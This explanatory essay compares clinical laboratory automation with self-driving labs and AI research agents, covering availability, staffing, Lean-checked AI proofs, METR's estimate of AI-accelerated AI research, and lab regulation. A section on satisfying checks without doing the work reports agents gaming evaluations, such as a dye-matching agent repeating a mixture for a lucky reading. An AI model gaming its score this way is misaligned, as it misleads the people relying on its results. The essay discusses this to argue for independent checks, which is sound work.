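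The layout helped because the three systems could work separately. If each was available 90% of the time, all three were working at once only 73% of the time, but at least one was working 99.9% of the time. Had the same robots been arranged in sequence on a single line, one breakdown would have stopped the whole line.

The systems also produced less than their daily rate suggests. When the paper appeared, they were running 90 samples a day, so 1,200 samples amounted to about 13 days' work in a month of about 21 working days. Downtime of 10% would explain only two of the eight missing days. Repeats, scheduled maintenance and a slower start to the project may account for the rest. An estimate of an automated laboratory's yearly output based on its best day is likely to be too high by a similar margin.

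This was also an easy case for automation because the group ran one method for about two years and could learn its faults. Closed-loop laboratories that keep changing their procedures will keep encountering new faults.

### Stoppages overnight

The A-Lab at Berkeley runs through the night without staff. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container halts the work, and the robots cannot always restart by themselves. Scientific American reports that a sleeping graduate student then receives an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. This resembles a hospital's on-call rota, except that nobody is in the building to load a tube by hand. Some early interfaces were improvised, and the team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

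Published accounts seldom state how long a closed-loop laboratory runs before it needs a person. The robot that mixed food colouring for Qin and colleagues ran without help for about three and a half hours at a time. The A-Lab's output is indirect evidence, averaging 21 recipes a day in its first campaign but only about 4.5 samples a day over its first year and a half. A laboratory also stands idle between projects, so the difference doesn't measure breakdowns alone, but it shows how far the rate in a good fortnight can be from the long-run average.

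*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists the A-Lab and Adam among the few platforms at level four of a five-level autonomy scale modelled on the one for driverless cars. The level depends on which tasks the machines do, so a laboratory that stops every night can have the same level as one that runs for a month.

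The same paper, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests a way to shorten the stoppages: a person steers a robot arm with a three-dimensional mouse while watching through a camera on the arm's wrist. Six people with little experience of such controls made 86 attempts to clear three simulated faults, which were a vial transfer that had stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They succeeded 70.5% of the time with all six directions of movement on one knob, and 80.4% of the time with tilting moved to separate keys. They also finished about 26 seconds sooner with the separate keys. The time saving is fairly convincing, but the difference in success amounts to four or five attempts out of 43 and could easily be chance.

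A failed attempt could mean a collision or an overstretched arm, so a bad repair can cause a second fault. In a second test, eight people had to line up the arm's camera with a marker while avoiding obstacles. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but everyone succeeded by the sixth. The team also used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, tidy glassware and throw away sharp waste. With such an arm, a graduate student could do this kind of work from bed as well as check the laboratory through a camera.

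### Agents that diagnose faults

The Livermore operators already knew what had gone wrong, but in a real stoppage someone has to diagnose the fault before fixing it. An AI agent that watches the cameras and reads the instrument logs could diagnose it within minutes. Availability depends heavily on how long diagnosis takes. If a laboratory stops once in every 50 hours of running, always at night, and a person needs eight hours to arrive and fix it, the laboratory is available about 86% of the time.

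| Response to a stoppage | Average time lost | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone comes in the next morning | 8 hours | 86% |
| A person at home spends 15 minutes with a robot arm and clears 80% of faults; the rest wait for morning | 1.85 hours | 96% |
| An agent spends 5 minutes and clears 80%; the person at home clears 80% of the others; the rest wait | 27 minutes | 99% |

The 80% comes from the Livermore trials, and the last row is optimistic because a person at home often won't be able to fix the faults that an agent can't. But the machines in all three rows break down equally often, and the large gain comes from removing the wait. In the last row, about 70% of the lost time comes from the 1 in 25 stoppages that wait until morning. Once agents handle the common faults, a laboratory's availability will depend mainly on spare parts and on how fast someone can reach the building.

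Agents can also make a long experiment more likely to finish. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent detects 80% of failures and retries the step once, the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 79%. If it detects every failure, the chance is 95%. A retry works only if the sample survives, so it can help when a gripper misses a vial but not when the vial breaks. Bai and colleagues' agent already intervenes like this when a script goes wrong.

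The evidence on diagnosis is mixed but encouraging. The agent on Google's pipetting robot found that dye was clinging to the tips, but it mistook badly positioned tips for poor mixing. A wrong diagnosis usually only wastes time while the machine is stopped, but if the agent restarts it with the fault still there, the laboratory may collect bad data all night and use them to choose the next experiments. Hospital laboratories guard against this by running control samples after a repair before releasing results. A closed loop could do the same after every recovery by an agent, using a few wells on a plate.

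An agent also adds another component that can fail. A laboratory whose agent runs on a company's servers stops choosing experiments when the network or the company's service fails, much as the newborn-screening laboratories stopped when they lost their connection. Outages matter more when experiments are short. The Berkeley glovebox laboratory heats each batch for about 21 hours, so an hour without its language model would barely affect its work. A robot that measures a new mixture every few minutes would stand idle unless it had a list of approved experiments to run during the outage.

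## The work that stayed with people

When neither an agent nor a remote operator can clear a stoppage, someone must be able to reach the laboratory and do the work by hand. Hospital laboratories still employ many such people. Automation greatly reduced the labour each test requires, but the United States has more laboratory workers now than in 2001.

### Output per worker

Felder, in *Advances in Clinical Laboratory Automation* (2014), estimated that automation affected about 80% of the testing in a clinical laboratory but only about half of the manual labour. Felder gave no source, so both figures are an experienced observer's judgement. If they are right, machines that did all of that half would let each worker handle only twice as many tests, assuming the other half stayed the same. A tenfold gain would require machines to do 90% of the labour.

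ARUP roughly reached the twofold limit. Hawker reports that it billed 4,000 units (roughly, tests) per technical employee per quarter in 1998, 6,300 in 2003 and 8,406 in 2009, a 2.1-fold rise. Growth slowed from about 9.5% a year in the first five years to about 5% in the next six, as one would expect if ARUP automated the easiest work first. The match with Felder's estimate may be a coincidence, because ARUP also reorganised its work and bought new software.

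UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts installed a track in 2002. By 2007 its core laboratory was running 86,000 tests a year per FTE, up from 71,000, but the workload had doubled to more than 10 million tests. If the core laboratory did all of that work, its staff grew from about 70 to at least 116. A hospital in Jackson, Tennessee, did cut staff, but only by five FTEs, about 3% of the total, as its volume rose from 4 million to 5 million tests a year.

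### Jobs and vacancies in the United States

The official job counts cover technologists, who usually have a bachelor's degree, and technicians, whose training is usually shorter. The 2001 count comes from the Center for California Health Workforce Studies' *The Clinical Laboratory Workforce* (2005). Later counts come from two editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Clinical Laboratory Technologists and Technicians*, the newer one updated in August 2026, and from the national figures in O*NET OnLine's *Illinois Employment Trends*.

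| Year | Jobs | Official projection at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 297,000 | 355,000 by 2012 |
| 2006 | 319,000 | 362,000 by 2016 |
| 2024 | 351,200 | 357,200 by 2034 |
| 2025 | 343,000 | 352,400 by 2035 |

Laboratory employment rose by about 15% between 2001 and 2025, while the population grew by about a fifth. Testing grew faster than either for as long as comparable counts exist. The Institute of Medicine's *Medicare Laboratory Payment Policy* (2000) puts the 1999 total at 5.7 billion tests, and by about 2007 the federal count was nearly 6.8 billion, 19% higher. Dividing tests by jobs suggests that each worker handled about 10% more tests in the mid-2000s than around 2000. At the earlier rate, the mid-2000s volume would have required roughly 34,000 more workers.

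Laboratories therefore used the labour they saved to run more tests. The estimate is rough because the years do not match exactly, and the Institute of Medicine's committee warned that reliable data on the industry were scarce. The national gain is also far smaller than ARUP's, since most laboratories had no track and the job counts include departments that work largely by hand. Some of the savings probably went to those who paid for the tests, as Tadano argued happened in Japan. American spending on laboratory services fell by more than 10% between 1993 and 1998, even though Medicare patients were each having more tests.

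Forecasters twice overestimated the growth in laboratory jobs. Employment in 2024 was below the number they had projected for 2012. Automation may explain part of the shortfall, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now warns that it may dampen demand. A shortage of trained people could also have lowered employment, because the count excludes unfilled posts. The drop in employment from 2024 to 2025 could be the start of a decline or just a revision between two rounds of estimates. The current forecast still includes about 20,800 openings a year, more than 95% of them to replace people who leave.

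The American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) has surveyed vacancies since 1988. In 2002, 7.0% of certified technologist posts were vacant, and the rate was 11.1% in hospitals with fewer than 300 beds. A later survey, done before the pandemic, found rates from 4.7% to about 11% across departments, according to Lab Manager's *As Seasoned Lab Professionals Retire, Certified Staff Needed to Supply Future Workforce*. By 2022 the core laboratory, usually the most automated department, had the highest rate at 18%, according to AABB's *ASCP Publishes Results of 2022 Vacancy Survey* (2023). In 2024 the highest rate was 28.5%, in anatomic pathology, where people cut and stain tissue, according to AABB's *ASCP Publishes Results of 2024 Vacancy Survey* (2025).

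These figures do not show that automation failed to save labour. Laboratories that cannot hire are the most likely to buy a track, as Kochi did, so shortages and automation often occur together. Anatomic pathology also went from the lowest vacancy rate before the pandemic to the highest in 2024, which a change in technology could hardly explain.

The supply of trained people is a better explanation. ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, reports that accredited training programmes fell from 659 in 1992 to 468 in 2002. Many hospitals had already closed their own schools in the 1970s and 1980s as payments and enrolment declined. Retirement adds to the problem. *The American Society for Clinical Pathology 2024 Vacancy Survey of medical laboratories* (2025) found rising retirement rates in 10 of 17 departments.

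### The tasks that remained

| Task | Why people kept it |
|---|---|
| Drawing blood | Veins differ, patients move, and someone has to check who the patient is |
| Handling exceptions | Odd containers, torn labels and clotted samples each need different treatment |
| Troubleshooting | Faults vary, and a repair takes both a diagnosis and a pair of hands |
| Validating new methods and rules | The laboratory does it once per change, and someone must decide how much disagreement is acceptable |
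| Interpreting unusual results | The answer depends on the patient's history, which the laboratory's software often lacks |
| Talking to doctors | The doctor may not know which test would answer the question |

Most of these tasks resemble the many uncommon procedures in research, because each variant comes up too rarely to justify its own machine, but together they are a lot of work. At UMass, 80 to 85% of about 4,400 chemistry and haematology specimens a day went on the track, which left roughly 650 to 900 for people to handle. At ARUP, a similar share of tubes did not suit the sorters.

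Phlebotomists in a large hospital draw blood thousands of times a day, but the task was hard to automate because it is physically difficult and happens at the bedside. Felder notes that nearly a quarter of first attempts fail, and that in 2014 a company was already developing a robot to find the vein and insert the needle.

Automation did remove some of the conversation between doctors and the lab. When St. Mary's in Montreal automated, doctors' calls fell by about 80%. Most of the lost calls were presumably about late results, and those that remained were more likely to be real questions about a patient.

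Robots are taking over some of the carrying and handling. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a pilot at Mayo Clinic in which a mobile robot moved specimens between intake and sorting and completed every task without an escort. Moxi, a wheeled hospital robot with an arm, had reportedly made more than 1.25 million deliveries of samples, medicines, supplies and other items in over 25 hospitals by 2025. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, a robot arm took over repetitive tube handling. Another arm picked colonies from culture plates, a job that microbiology tracks had mostly not automated. A person taught it the movement by guiding it by hand, and the microbes it picked were identified about as reliably as those picked by skilled technologists.

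The robots do not yet solve the harder exceptions, and they often need custom interfaces, as the early tracks did. Language models could help more with the tasks that depend on words and records. A model that can read a patient's notes has access to history that simple release rules lacked, and it can draft a validation plan or answer a doctor's question. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that most uses of AI in clinical laboratories are at an early stage and that staff may stop trusting a system after seeing it make a mistake. The barrier is now more often a lack of proven reliability than a lack of ability. Clearing a blocked track takes physical work as well as a diagnosis, so troubleshooting will probably stay with people longer than interpretation.

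Automation also created work. In one hospital that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, a full automation track let staff run more tests without extra hires, but jobs shifted towards oversight, troubleshooting and the software that connects the analysers. The experts interviewed for the California study had expected laboratories to need more technicians and fewer technologists. But the number of technologists then rose from about 150,000 in 2001 to 167,000 in 2006, while technicians rose only from 147,000 to 151,000. The period is short, but the figures fit a pattern in which machines take the simpler work.

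More skilled jobs were not necessarily more interesting. ASCP followed a group of technologists from 1993 to 2002, and 186 of them answered every year. The share who were very satisfied with the challenge of their work fell from 37% to 17%. In 2002, 64% still did routine tests frequently, and the same share rarely or never did specialised ones.

### Losing the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is risky to automate the easy tasks and leave people the difficult ones. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then expect the same people to take over when the automation fails. But people lose skill without practice, and failures usually happen in unusual conditions that require more skill than normal. Someone who has only been watching also has to work out what the process is doing before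 acting.

Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned when they ran it by hand, which their successors will not have. She ended with the irony that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

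The Shenzhen hospital's fault records illustrate the problem. A technologist who works five of the week's 21 shifts will be present for about one fault in four. With one hardware fault a week, each person deals with one about every month, which is reasonable practice. Software faults came about once a quarter, so each person saw about one a year. After the hospital improved its systems, software faults fell to about one a year, so a technologist might now wait four years to see one.

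The laboratory evidence that people miss rare faults when monitoring is stronger than the evidence that they lose manual skills. ARUP's staff caught only about half of the rare mislabelled tubes before testing. Bainbridge's argument predicts such misses, although some of the labels may have been hard to read. The claim that staff lose the ability to sort, spin and load tubes rests mainly on the judgement of people who run laboratories. The collapse in testing at Synnovis is weak evidence of lost skill, because the laboratories had lost their computers.

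Drills are the obvious remedy. Four hours of manual work every quarter would take less than 1% of a full-time employee's year. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator. Rotating staff through the exceptions may take even less extra time, since a laboratory already processes hundreds of these tubes by hand each day. If the same few people always handle them, everyone else loses the practice.

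But practice cannot replace the missing staff. If ARUP's 2009 workforce had fallen back to its 1998 output, it could have done less than half of its work, no matter how skilled everyone was. Laboratories also don't need to preserve every old skill. Nobody trains technologists to do chemistry as it was done before the AutoAnalyzer, because the sensible backup for a failed analyser is another analyser. Drills are most useful for the steps that staff will have to do by hand, such as registering samples on paper and loading tubes directly.

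### Staffing an autonomous laboratory

Closed-loop laboratories start with very few people. The Innovative Genomics Institute, a genome-editing centre in Berkeley, is studying the gut microbes of a herd of cattle to find a way to reduce the herd's methane. An automated system uses computer vision to spot unusual microbial growth, with the aim of isolating the organisms that feed the methane producers. According to Scientific American, the setup cost $1 million and runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

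The pairing makes sense because one person understands the machine and the other knows what a strange colony might be. But the count includes only the people who run the system. Others have to sample the cattle and interpret the terabytes of data. Two people also cannot cover nights and weekends, because keeping one post staffed around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. That is why the A-Lab sends alerts to a graduate student at night.

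People at the A-Lab now refine the machines and decide what the laboratory should investigate. Scientific American calls them architects of the process. The staff at Ginkgo did similar work when they replaced stock solutions that the robots dispensed badly and bought the ingredients GPT-5 specified. Much of this work is troubleshooting, exception handling and validation, which hospitals also left to people. But a hospital has a large technical staff who once did the work by hand, while a new autonomous laboratory may never have had one.

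### Who notices the unexpected result

Some discoveries began with a result that nobody was looking for. Of Two Minds' newsletter essay *The Prepared Mind* describes how, in 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed spots of light to anaesthetised cats while recording from single brain cells. For about a month they found nothing. Then, as Hubel slid a glass slide into the projector, a cell began firing rapidly. It was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, which led them to discover that some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. The essay argues that a laboratory built to eliminate deviations would have eliminated the accident that led to this discovery.

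The essay's example of a fault that machines miss is less convincing. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra AI, describes returning to a finished run and finding growth in the negative control, which should have stayed empty. The essay suggests that a system built for throughput would overlook this. A hospital's release software would catch it, because one of its simplest rules is to hold results when a control fails.

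Agents have also noticed things they were not told to look for, such as the nonspecific binders in Google's aptamer study and the uneven yields that GPT-5 reported. But Google's pipetting agent missed badly placed tips that a person saw on video. What an agent can notice depends heavily on the data it receives. A log of Hubel and Wiesel's experiment would have listed the slides but not the moving shadow of a slide's edge that made the neuron fire. An agent with the sound of the neuron firing and a video of the screen could have matched the firing to the moving edge, then repeated the movement exactly to check.

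The software must also be designed to follow up odd results. A loop that scores only protein yield will treat a strange result as a bad recipe. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told the essay's author that a chatbot can point out what is surprising about a result if someone thinks to ask. SciLink, a system of agents for materials research, automatically assesses whether an observation is new and links it to follow-up simulations. A closed loop could likewise reserve a few runs in each round for following up its strangest results.

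Training the next generation is the harder problem. Stuart Firestein, a neuroscientist at Columbia, says in the essay that scientists learn to recognise a meaningful anomaly through years of bench work, much of which fails. The historian Marc Aidinoff adds that start-ups that automate graduate students' work will eventually have no former graduate students to hire. Bainbridge's warning about successors applies to research too.

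The argument has limits. Firestein admits that his thesis from the 1980s would take a few days with modern imaging, and the field still has good scientists. In the essay, a graduate student who operates on mice says she wishes she had more time to think. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that people who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions, while those who wait three months lose interest. Students in an automated laboratory could see far more results in five years than Firestein did, and may learn to judge them sooner.

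Students would still get no practice in the manual work unless someone paid for it. Hospital technologists learn much of theirs in accredited courses, but many hospitals closed their schools when money became tight. Research groups have trained people more cheaply, by having students do experiments the group needed anyway. An automated laboratory could keep some of that arrangement by asking students to repeat a random 2% of its runs by hand. At the Berkeley glovebox laboratory, students would have repeated seven of the 352 samples, and each repeat would also have been an independent check on the robots.

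## Research agents that work only on computers

Research agents that work only on computers prove theorems, analyse data that other people collected, or write and test AI software. Their experiments are calculations, so students have nothing to repeat at a bench. Several of the problems that shaped hospital automation do not arise for these agents.

Research agents that work only on computers have no sample tubes to label, spin or uncap and no track that can jam overnight, although they still stop when their servers fail. A failed step rarely spoils anything, because the software can save a copy of its work and try again. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, an agent that notices each failure and gets up to three tries per step will finish more than 99% of the time. But if it does not notice a failure, the error carries into every later step.

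Setup cost also matters much less. A robot's script has to run many times to recover that cost, but a proof needs to succeed only once. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of those three hours at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced papers on 372. If each failure cost as much as each success, the total comes to $1,000 to $11,000 per problem with a paper, which is still cheap for research.

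An agent can therefore produce results faster than people can check them. Mathematics is the field where checking is easiest to automate.

### Computer-checked proofs

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, all written by an unreleased model. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

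By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for work at this level. The withdrawals and repairs affected 2.4% of the papers. This figure includes only errors that somebody noticed after mathematicians had four days to read the papers. The Padua hospital's count of mistakes was also limited to errors that somebody noticed.

About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. It checks long proofs as strictly as short ones, so a sign error would make the check fail. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the checker works, since a single sign error had a better than even chance of falling in a paper without code.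 The stronger reason to trust the checker is that it checks every step.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that the most important gap left by the check is that the statement in the code may not be the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A programmer could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would still accept it as well formed, though it could never be proved.

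Anyone who tried to write the proof would immediately discover that mistake. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a slip required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be true for a reason unrelated to Fermat's theorem, and the proof would pass.

Experts can usually spot such slips in a short statement. A statement is shorter when more of its concepts are already defined in Mathlib, Lean's library, which human experts have checked. OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A reader who trusts Lean can check those nine lines instead of the whole paper.

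At the other extreme is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof the company Axiom recently verified in Lean. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because most mistakes in the definitions would have made it false. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could still have gone unnoticed.

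| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does each step follow from the one before? | Lean |
| Is the formal statement the theorem in the paper? | A person who reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code cover the paper's main result? | A comparison of the two; in about 38 of 290 cases it did not |
| Are the results that the paper relies on correct? | Lean, if the code includes their proofs; otherwise other mathematicians |
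| Does the result matter, and does the paper meet academic standards? | Other mathematicians |

OpenAI had never said that the code in the table's 38 cases covered the main theorems, so these cases were not attempts to mislead. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a release from December. OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that resembles a four-dimensional sphere but has a different smooth structure. Lean verified one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but not the manuscripts' further claim that there are infinitely many.

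Papers can be disputed over academic standards even when their mathematics is sound. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers a dispute in August over earlier OpenAI papers. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper, but some mathematicians wanted the company held to the same academic standards as they are.

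The checker can also fail. In 2026 Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Running the same proof through a separately written checker guards against this, much as a second analyser guards against a faulty first one. Some proofs also need unusual computing resources to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

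### The shortage of reviewers

If a specialist needed 20 hours to review each paper, reviewing all 722 manuscripts would take about seven years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, each review would cost $2,000, more than the computing behind the average result. Few people can review any given paper, and many of them would rather work on their own papers.

The papers also depend on one another. The same release settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by proving that no procedure can decide whether any given equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either one could invalidate it, just as the sign error spread to two dependent papers. Similarly, a jar of the wrong powder in the closed-loop laboratory spoils every recipe that uses it.

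Formal proofs relieve the shortage because they reduce most of the work to reading a statement. They also no longer require a Lean specialist. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a mathematician's account, describes how anyone in the field with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. If authors did this before submitting, referees could spend their time judging whether the definitions are right and the result is interesting.

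In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. They have good reason to worry about definitions, because a wrong definition in a shared library, like a badly calibrated analyser, affects everything that depends on it while each individual check still passes.

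### Agents that speed up AI research

No program can certify that a new way of training an AI model is better than the old one. Researchers have to train a model the new way, which takes computing power, and then test it on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. The results are noisy and may not hold for a larger model.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has estimated how much AI speeds up this work at one company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying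 internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth rate after October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
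| Index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the report. Anyone who looks only at public models could still argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

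METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current speed-up, and guesses that about 80% of it is due to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, that guess implies that AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

Readers cannot check the argument, which is its most serious limit. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning the models already solve most of the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's evaluators face the same difficulty with public models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, most benchmarks also use self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, unlike much of the work people do.

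Even so, it would be a mistake to dismiss the estimate.

A twofold speed-up matches what Anthropic's staff report, but some outside researchers had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour, estimates Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that better methods and more computing power had each contributed one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, methods have to contribute three to bring the total from two to four. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing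 power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, raised to about ten because the easiest ideas run out first.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since METR (2026) found in May that a similar staff survey provided little information, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

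In AI research, the computing power needed for experiments limits the gain from automation, much as the remaining manual work did in hospitals. But an AI model that speeds up research also helps to build its successor, which laboratory tracks never did, so the clinical record is a poor guide to how fast AI research will go. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

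### Agents that write whole papers

Other agents take a project from idea to finished manuscript. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) began work on February 12, 2026, and wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) analysed the first 103 papers using scores from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer.

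About 78 of the 103 papers (75.7%) scored between 5 and 6, which Pal and Mueller label acceptable. Roughly a fifth scored below 5, and very few scored above 6. The low-scoring papers more often compared their method with weak alternatives, left out related work, or lacked proper statistical tests. Pal and Mueller conclude that rigour, more than novelty, separates the better papers from the worse ones. But the same reviewer supplied both the scores and the criticisms, so some agreement between them was inevitable.

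A hospital's proficiency test compares a result with an accepted value, while the automated reviewer judges how a paper reads, so these figures are not error rates in the clinical sense. A paper with a bug in its code and a tidy statistics section could score 6. Measuring the real error rate would require rerunning a random sample of the experiments, which is much easier for FARS than for a wet laboratory because FARS publishes its code.

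### Satisfying the check without doing the work

A blood analyser's drift does not depend on its quality control results, so repeated checks eventually catch it. In the earlier potassium example, each check had a 71% chance of missing the drift, but the chance of ten in a row missing it was only about 3%.

Training an agent to score well strengthens whatever raised the score, whether that was good work or a shortcut the designers overlooked. The errors that survive are therefore the ones the check cannot detect, and repeating the check will not reveal them. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The comparison with clinical laboratories is weakest here, because their methods assume that faults arise independently of the tests used to find them.

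In a mild example, the dye-matching agent that Qin and colleagues tested repeated nearly the same mixture to get a lucky reading. With normally distributed noise, the best of 20 readings is on average almost two standard deviations better than the true value, so repeating a mixture improves the score without improving the match.

Hospital staff can rerun a failed control only a few times a shift, and colleagues may notice, whereas an agent can try thousands of variations in an hour.

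King argues that science suits AI because "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not try to mislead anyone. This is true, but an agent observes nature only through measurements, and a measurement can reward the wrong thing. Agents that work only on computers are often further removed from nature, since their score may come from a benchmark or another program's evaluation. Formal proof is the main exception. Lean checks every step, so an agent can take shortcuts only through the theorem statement, the definitions or bugs in the checker.

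Li concludes that the evaluator should be independent of the system it judges, and that passing a test does not settle how strong a claim the result supports. For example, beating a benchmark does not by itself show that a program will do well on other tasks. For mathematics, independence could mean that a person or a separate system writes the formal statement before the agent starts on the proof. For AI research, it could mean keeping some test data out of the agent's reach.

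### Tools that direct reviewers' attention

Pal and Mueller built AIMC to help people decide which of an agent's papers to read. It maps the papers by subject, shows which weaknesses tend to occur together and how they change over time, and plots each paper's novelty against its review score. A researcher might start with the borderline papers, look for the faults they share, and then read the unusual ones closely. Pal and Mueller note that the tool does not judge whether a claim is true.

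This is a sensible way to find recurring faults, which are hard to see one paper at a time. A laboratory that learns that its agent keeps choosing weak comparisons can fix the agent instead of correcting each paper. The tool can find individual errors only as well as its automated reviewer can. Pal and Mueller warn that automated reviewers may repeat the mistakes of the systems they review. If the reviewer misses the same error as the agent, the charts will not show it.

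Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, ten of them with a serious error, and reviewers have time to read 25. If they choose at random, they will find two or three of the errors on average. If a tool flags 20 papers that include six of the errors, they will find six by reading those 20. But the other four errors are among the 80 papers the tool passed, and reviewers who trust the flags will miss them.

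The reviewers should therefore spend their other five readings on unflagged papers chosen at random. Only one in 20 unflagged papers has an error, so they will usually find none in a batch. Over ten batches, though, they should find two or three papers with errors, enough to show that the tool is missing some.

Reviewers should also consider how many other papers depend on each one. A manuscript's score doesn't measure this, and in OpenAI's release a single sign error invalidated three manuscripts. With a tool that counted these dependencies, reviewers could start with the results that the rest of the collection relies on.

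## Accreditation and outside checks

In many countries, outside bodies license hospital laboratories, inspect them and test their accuracy, while a research group can decide for itself how many of its agent's results anyone checks. Several large faults in laboratories still got past these checks or were discovered late, and they show what similar checks on automated research would have to do differently.

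### How American law treats a laboratory

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories had missed cancers in cervical smears. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs health insurance for older people, enforces the law.

CLIA grades tests by how easy they are to get wrong. The simplest, such as dipstick pregnancy tests, are "waived". A clinic that runs only waived tests needs a certificate but faces no routine inspection or proficiency testing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scores every other test from one to three on seven criteria, such as the training it requires and the judgement needed to read the result. A total of 12 or less makes the test moderately complex, and a higher total makes it highly complex. Steps that a machine performs by itself get the lowest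 score, so automation can move a test into an easier category.

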